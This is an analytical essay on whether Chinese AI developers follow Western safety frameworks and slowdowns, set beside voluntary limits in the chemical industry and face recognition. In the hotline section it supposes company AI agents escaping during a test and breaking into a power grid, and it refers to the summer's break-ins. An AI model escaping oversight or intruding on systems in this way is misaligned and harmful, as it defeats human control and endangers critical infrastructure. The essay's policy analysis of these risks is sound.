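Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) was one of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. All three missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework, whereas only three of the other seventeen signatories published nothing. 01.AI stopped training the largest models around that time, which partly excuses it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot never signed the commitments.

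In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed domestic AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺). The AI Industry Alliance organised the commitments. Government ministries helped set up the alliance, and a research academy under the industry ministry runs it.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
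| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources for managing severe risks | Set up a safety team or similar structure |
| Testing | Assess severe risks before release and during training | Test models for safety, including by simulated attack |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Protect data and computing infrastructure |
| Openness | Publish a framework and explain how outsiders are involved | Disclose more about models and safety measures |
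| Research | Keep improving ways to assess and reduce risk | Study the safety of frontier systems |
| Thresholds | Say what level of risk would be intolerable | None |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model that cannot be kept below the threshold | None |

The first five rows are similar enough to suggest that the Chinese drafters knew the Western documents. But the Chinese text has no thresholds and no promise to stop, which were the core of Anthropic's original policy. A company could keep all the Chinese commitments without delaying a model. The signatories also had a sponsor close to the state, and none named a Western company as its reason for signing.

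### A framework written in Shanghai

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the closest Chinese counterpart to the Western frameworks, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that trains its own models.

The Shanghai framework follows the same logic as the Western ones and covers much the same dangers, including hacking, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of human control. Each danger has two thresholds. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks an intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and can be released normally. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both, a rule that the industry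 commitments left out.

The framework also differs from most Western ones in how it assesses danger. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory's report on applying the framework, considers where a model is deployed, who might cause harm with it, and what abilities it gives them. Under this approach, the same hacking ability could count as more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that only vetted staff can use. OpenAI and Anthropic based their thresholds mainly on the ability itself.

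The laboratory tested Chinese and American models in seven areas and found that none had crossed a red line. None reached the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research, but most did for persuasion. The researchers could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons. The models dated from the first half of 2025 and were far weaker than today's. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in February with harder tests in five areas, leaving out biological and chemical weapons.

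This is good evidence that Chinese researchers have taken up Western ideas about frontier risk and developed them further, but much weaker evidence that Chinese companies have. The laboratory mostly tested models that other organisations had already released, so a bad result would not have obliged anyone to hold a model back. The developers with the strongest Chinese models have not adopted the framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had no published framework in June 2026.

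### What companies test and publish

The institute's experts gave all three companies a failing grade for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities, efforts to draw those abilities out, and testing by outsiders. The table also lists three Western companies with low grades for comparison.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
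| Z.ai | D- | C- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | F | D- | D |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Nationality doesn't fully explain these scores. Mistral, a French company that signed the Seoul commitments, came last, and Z.ai and Alibaba both scored above xAI. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey, and reviewers credited it with useful incident-response arrangements. They found Alibaba more open than its peers about how often its models misbehave. But Z.ai and DeepSeek both fell from a D in the previous edition, though the institute had added two indicators since then, which may account for some of the drop.

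The institute did not grade Moonshot or MiniMax. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2, a model it released in July 2025, does describe safety tests in which an automated tool sent the model requests about crime, weapons, misinformation and private data, some of them disguised. Moonshot counted how often the model responded safely. DeepSeek ran similar tests on its R1 model for a paper published in Nature in September 2025. Without an external filter, DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate, about level with a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. It rated safety higher with the filter added.

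These tests measure whether a model refuses, whereas the tests in Western frameworks mainly measure what a model could do if it didn't refuse. Refusals offer much less protection in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because users can retrain the open-weight model to comply. DeepSeek's filter does not come with the downloaded weights, and the company advised developers to install a similar one themselves.

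DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax have all published the weights of strong models. Publishing weights weakens other developers' restraint more than any other practice, and it makes commercial sense for most of these companies. A company that few foreigners have heard of can win users quickly by giving its model away, and it needs fewer scarce chips if those users run the model on their own machines. Alibaba has kept the weights of some of its largest Qwen models private and sells access to them. As with GPT-3, the choice of whether to publish seems to depend more on how a company hopes to make money than on how dangerous it thinks the model is.

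The best sign of a change is Z.ai's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons, which resembles OpenAI's postponement of its own open-weight models in 2025. A company gives something up when it delays a release, so this looks more like adopting a norm in practice than any document does. But Z.ai did not credit a Western example, and this single delay could also have had technical causes.

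### What the Chinese state requires

The main alternative explanation is that Chinese companies follow their government's rules and have little reason to follow Anthropic's example. China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023, a month before Anthropic's first policy. They require a company to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could sway opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes every major chatbot. Chinese developers therefore had to test their models before release at a time when American developers had only promised to do so.

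The tests mostly concern what a model says. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power or national unity, discrimination, and violations of privacy and commercial rights. The company must prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second limit is a check on excessive caution, which few Western frameworks have.

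A model could pass the standard's test by refusing 475 of the 500 forbidden questions, even if its answers to the other 25 would help someone build a weapon. The standard advises developers to watch for long-term dangers such as deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but it includes no test for them. The Interim Measures also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, and they do not limit how fast a company trains a model or what its own staff may do with it.

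More recent guidance comes closer to Western concerns. In September 2025 a national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (人工智能安全治理框架 2.0), which discusses nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, the spread of flaws through open models, and AI that escapes human control. It recommends grading risks by how capable a system is, where people use it and on what scale. But the framework is not binding and doesn't specify which test result should stop a release.

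The binding measures from the same period dealt with other matters. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls in general terms for better monitoring of AI risks. Draft rules from December 2025 concern chatbots that imitate human companions.

| Danger or activity | Binding rules | Guidance only |
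|---|---|---|
| Forbidden political and social content | Yes | |
| Unlabelled AI-generated media | Yes | |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Only as far as a general content test catches it | Yes |
| AI that escapes human control | No specific test | Yes |
| Speed of training | No | No |

The grades in the Future of Life Institute's index fit this explanation fairly well. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, where the Chinese government is strict, but failed on risk assessment, where the government mostly offers advice. The institute's reviewers wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". They called it "complete passivity" to leave the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance.

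The law doesn't fully explain how these companies behave. DeepSeek works under the same rules but scored much worse than the other two on current harms, a category that also includes privacy and military use. The law also can't explain why Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, unless officials privately asked it to. Chinese companies apparently have some room to be more careful than the law requires, but few have done so.

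### How China received the American slowdown

The first Chinese responses to Amodei's September essay were suspicious. Experts interviewed in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) said that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who did not both aimed to contain China. Two days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the executives' campaign to a wish to keep control of the market, pointing out that their companies were buying computing power faster and preparing to sell shares. Both articles appeared in a state-run newspaper, so they are better evidence of an officially acceptable view than of what engineers at DeepSeek think.

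A machine-generated brief on the Chinese technology site DoNews, *头部AI厂商放缓前沿研发，行业重心转向应用与盈利* (2026), summarises a research note from the brokerage CITIC Securities. According to the brief, the analysts thought leading AI companies were slowing frontier development because of regulatory costs, commercial pressure and a gap between what models could do and what customers used, and that the founders' ethics had little to do with it. An investor who believed this would see no reason for a Chinese company to copy the slowdown unless it faced the same pressures.

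Anthropic's six-week delay in November didn't change the tone. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a report for Chinese software developers, takes its headline from an online commenter who hoped Google would crush both Anthropic and OpenAI. Another commenter compared Anthropic to a runner who nears the finish line and then asks the government to close the track. The article describes the delay and the 14-day waiting period accurately and at length, so Chinese developers could easily learn what Anthropic had done. It also notes that Amodei wants safety cooperation with China while calling for tighter controls on chips, remote access to data centres and distillation.

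Combining a slowdown with an effort to cut off China's computing power probably makes Chinese companies less likely to follow Anthropic's example. When Hugging Face followed OpenAI's example in 2019, OpenAI wasn't also trying to cut off Hugging Face's computing power. Amodei combines the two because he thinks America can safely slow down only while it keeps its lead. A Chinese company can reasonably conclude that the slowdown was designed to keep it behind.

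At a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, senior Chinese advisers rejected American calls to slow frontier AI research (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy, but opposed restrictions that hinder development "simply because of one concern or another".

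China's leaders have been more supportive of AI safety, but not of slowing down. On November 19, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control. Trump opposed global rules there, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up.

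Chinese developers said little in public. Tencent announced in November that its next model would be late, apparently because it was short of chips. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) quotes an analyst who blames American export controls for delays across the industry. Someone who looked only at the dates might conclude that Tencent had followed Anthropic.

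### What the hotline does

The US and Chinese governments made more progress than the companies. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, they agreed in principle to hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel to alert each other to AI incidents. The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

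The channel is meant for emergencies. If an American company's agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for a US military attack, and a quick message could correct that mistake. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a system doesn't require strategic trust, because the two sides only have to acknowledge that both are vulnerable. He wanted named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures.

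By mid-November the governments had announced none of these. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or how either side should respond to an alert. Earlier hotlines give some reason to doubt that the channel would work. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

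A channel between governments also depends on what the governments know. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) compares it with the nuclear risk centres that Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987. Those centres sent messages about weapons that the two governments controlled, whereas private companies control frontier AI models. Some of the summer's break-ins became known only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed argues that the channel would be pointless without regulation that makes companies accountable.

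The agreement does not limit training or require anyone to withhold a model. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that it would do little to reduce competition and did not include companies. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent stressed a different result, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the two presidents met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to chips.

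The talks could still lead one country to adopt the other's safety practices. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If Chinese officials liked an American test for biological risk, they could add it to the registration rules, and every large Chinese developer would have to run it. China's summary of the September agreement did not mention such exchanges.

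### No imitation, or slow imitation?

A sceptic can argue that China's example refutes the first-mover reply. Anthropic published its policy more than three years ago, and no leading Chinese developer has published anything comparable. Yet Chinese companies can clearly learn from American ones. Amodei estimates that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, and in September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models' answers on a large scale, an accusation Beijing called groundless. If Chinese companies can match American models' abilities within a year, three years should have been enough to write down some thresholds.

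The opposing view is that Chinese practice does follow Western norms, but late and through official bodies. The Chinese industry commitments came 15 months after Anthropic's policy, the Shanghai framework 22 months after it, and the government's second governance framework 24 months after it. Both later documents cover catastrophic danger more fully than the industry commitments do, though only the Shanghai framework includes a rule about stopping. Because Chinese companies wait for the state, whether a standards committee adopts a norm may matter more than whether individual companies do. A committee can bind every company at once, which voluntary imitation in America has never done.

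The dates support this view for documents but not yet for developers' conduct. The view is also hard to disprove, because its defenders can say that any missing safeguard is still coming. It would be more convincing if Beijing made tests for dangerous abilities a condition of registration, or if several Chinese companies held back open weights because of such tests. Even then, much of the change might be due to the Seoul summit, Chinese researchers or the summer's accidents. No Chinese document from this period cites a Western company's restraint as its reason.

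Chinese adoption matters more the longer the restraint lasts. If Chinese developers are 26 weeks behind and the American companies all wait six weeks, the frontier is delayed by the full six weeks even if the Chinese developers don't wait, and the American lead shrinks to 20 weeks. If the Chinese developers kept up their pace, four such delays would use up 24 weeks of the lead, and a fifth would put one of them in front. American developers can therefore take short pauses without Chinese imitation, as long as they copy one another. But they can't keep a dangerous capability out of circulation without Chinese cooperation, because a Chinese developer that reaches it may publish the weights.

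## What have voluntary limits achieved in other industries and on face recognition?

The American chemical industry's voluntary safety programme apparently did not reduce its members' pollution in its first dozen years, when it did not require outside inspections. Some evidence suggests that ISO 14001, a standard with outside audits, did better. The closest case within AI is face recognition. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited their sales to American police in the same week of June 2020, but most police departments bought the technology from other companies.

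### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the whole industry's reputation, because most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

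The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. They called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but a decade later it had not expelled any.

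In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme worked. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report the toxic chemicals they release. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business.

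Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. However, this check relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined, which would mean it changed the behaviour of firms that had made no commitment.

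A simple comparison can still mislead, because companies choose whether to join. If those that join find pollution hardest to cut, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example of the method. Suppose local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey makes Dow more likely to join. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to that plant's own pollution. The researchers used such cases to separate the effect of membership from the characteristics of the plants that tend to be members.

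Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent on average. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equalled nearly four years of reductions. The estimate depends on the New Jersey plant affecting the Louisiana plant only through membership. It would be wrong if, for example, Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana.

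The programme seems to have worked better against accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that members' safety improved. This may be because an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

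### Why the worst performers join

If nobody checks members' conduct, joining helps companies with bad records most. They get the same badge as clean companies, and after an accident they can argue in court that they followed accepted practice. A clean company gains little by joining because it can already point to its own emissions. Companies with famous names also joined Responsible Care more often, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. The membership therefore included both companies that wanted the industry to improve and companies that wanted protection from criticism.

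King and Lenox describe the result as a smoke screen. Without a common programme, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, which helps outsiders tell careful companies from careless ones. This becomes harder once they all follow the same codes. The effect can be worse than decoupling, the gap between an organisation's formal policies and its daily work, because a company under less pressure may do less than it would have done without the policy.

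### What outside audits add

ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. A site that wants certification must review its environmental practices, make a plan to improve them and assign people to carry it out. An outside auditor normally checks this management system and returns every year. Setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site. Like Responsible Care, the standard doesn't set limits on pollution.

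In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied 3,709 American facilities, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of 2000 and 2001 that each facility spent violating clean air rules. After adjusting for past violations and for the kinds of facility that tend to seek certification, they estimated that certification reduced time in violation by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

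Most of that effect comes from the adjustment. Without it, certified facilities were in violation 11.4 percent of the time and the others 12.5 percent, a difference of about four days a year. Potoski and Prakash also had no direct evidence that the audits were responsible, although the managers and regulators they interviewed repeatedly said that audits discouraged cheating. Their second paper, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than others did. But *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, lists several studies that found no such effect, and suggests that some heavy polluters may seek certification to get fewer inspections.

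The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme made independent certification compulsory for all members in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme improve. If that is right, criticism from outsiders with good data brought improvements that the members' example to one another had not.

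American nuclear power companies had a stronger form of self-regulation. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspected its own members, and King and Lenox cite research describing it as highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the power to close a plant. It twice gave the commission its own assessments, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

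### Three companies in one week

In June 2020, Americans were protesting against police violence after an officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis. Critics had long warned that face recognition made more mistakes with women and people of colour, and that police might use it against Black and Latino neighbourhoods. On Monday, June 8, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" face recognition (Axios, *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). On Wednesday, Amazon barred police from using its face recognition service, Rekognition, for a year. On Thursday, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company would not sell the technology to police until there was a national law (Michigan Public, 2020).

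| Company | Limit in June 2020 | Known police business at the time | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | No "general purpose" face recognition | Tests with the New York police | Signed a British contract in 2023 that includes face matching for law enforcement |
| Amazon | No police use of Rekognition for a year | Some, of unknown value | Extended the ban indefinitely in 2021; the FBI disclosed a Rekognition project in 2024 |
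| Microsoft | No sales to US police before a national law | None, by its own account | Still barred use by state and local police in 2023 |

The speed suggests that IBM influenced the other two, and its announcement must have made selling more awkward for them. But all three could have been responding separately to the same political crisis. They faced the same protests, and Democrats in Congress were drafting a police reform bill that would have restricted the technology. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon wrote that it hoped the year would give Congress time to make rules, and did not mention IBM.

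The companies also gave up little. Microsoft said it had not been selling face recognition to police. IBM had tested its software with the New York police, but the San Mateo Daily Journal reported that it was unclear whether it had contracts with other forces. Amazon did give up existing use of its product, but it exempted organisations that used Rekognition to find missing children and trafficking victims. The Independent noted a year later that most police departments used lesser-known firms for face recognition.

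Those specialised firms would have had to join for the limits to keep the technology from the police. A large cloud company can drop face recognition with little effect on its business, but a company that sells little else would be giving up most of its business. *Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data* (Kimery, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a vendor called Vidizmo was offering software to add face recognition to data exported from Flock's number-plate cameras. Police demand also continued. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up* reports that the FBI had begun five new projects to generate leads from suggested face matches and other data, and was already using four of them.

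### How long the limits lasted

IBM's limit was the first to weaken. In August 2020, two months after its letter, the company signed a £7 million contract for a British police database (Biometric Update, *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*). IBM was to supply an interface for police to search for matches with an existing biometric system. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government for a platform that would match faces for immigration officials and later for police.

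Wilding points out in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that the new platform would compare a person's photo with a whole database. In September 2020, IBM had called this the type of face recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance". IBM replied that the platform would identify suspects from stored photos, could not process video, and was not general-purpose. That wording left IBM room to build a custom system for one customer. Google had also distinguished between general-purpose and custom systems in its weapons pledge, but treated custom systems as the greater concern.

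Amazon extended its ban "until further notice" in May 2021. When Wilding asked in 2023, Amazon said the ban still applied to police departments that wanted to compare faces in criminal investigations, and Microsoft referred to its policy against use by state or local police in the United States. There is no public sign that either company has since lifted its ban. But Microsoft's wording leaves out federal agencies and foreign police. In January 2024 FedScoop reported that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's Rekognition. Neither Amazon nor the Justice Department would say whether the project involved face recognition.

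Congress has not passed the national law that Amazon and Microsoft said they were waiting for. IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) reports that Representative Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced their bill in September 2026. It would stop federal agencies from using face recognition unless Congress explicitly authorised it, according to Kimery's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (2026). So the companies' restraint has not led to federal legislation, although it may have made such a law easier to propose.

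### Which conditions AI developers meet

Checks by outsiders seem to matter most. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who have no stake in the result and can see what each company does. Embedded evaluators could fill this role at Anthropic and OpenAI. They could learn more than an ISO 14001 auditor, who checks only the management system, but the companies could still restrict what they publish.

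Outsiders also have less to measure in AI than in the chemical industry. King and Lenox could compare thousands of factories because the law required each one to report its emissions every year in the same units. No public record shows how close each training run came to a disaster. Outsiders can test a released model themselves, an advantage over studying a chemical plant, but this doesn't help with models that companies use only internally.

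Industries have difficulty penalizing their own members, partly because competition law restricts what companies can do to a rival that breaks a shared rule. Penalties usually depend on a government. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care in Australia, suggests that most firms may comply voluntarily only if someone forces the remaining few to comply. California can fine AI developers that violate their own frameworks, but the White House Accord has no penalties.

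The US government's power to force a model off the market, which it used against Anthropic in June 2026, resembles the nuclear regulator's. But the government did not use that power to enforce an industry standard or to punish a broken safety commitment. The threat of a shutdown encourages companies to stay on good terms with officials. It would support voluntary commitments better if companies that broke them were more likely to face a shutdown than companies that kept them.

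The small number of frontier developers should help, because six companies can watch one another more easily than 1,500 can. The nuclear industry also had few members. However, regulation limited competition between nuclear power companies, which it does not do for AI developers, so a nuclear company that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing customers.

Developers of open-weight models could also undercut a limit, as specialised vendors did in face recognition, but more slowly. Police could buy face recognition from a specialist immediately, whereas open-weight models lag months behind the best closed ones.

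The earlier cases differ most from frontier AI in how much companies had to give up. Amazon and Microsoft could keep their limits for years because police sales were a tiny part of their business, but for the same reason the limits did little to keep the technology from the police. Some AI safeguards also require little sacrifice, such as filters that block help with biological weapons, and these have spread. Frontier developers are the main suppliers of the most capable models, so they could achieve much more by delaying training than Microsoft did with its limits, but they would also have to give up much more.
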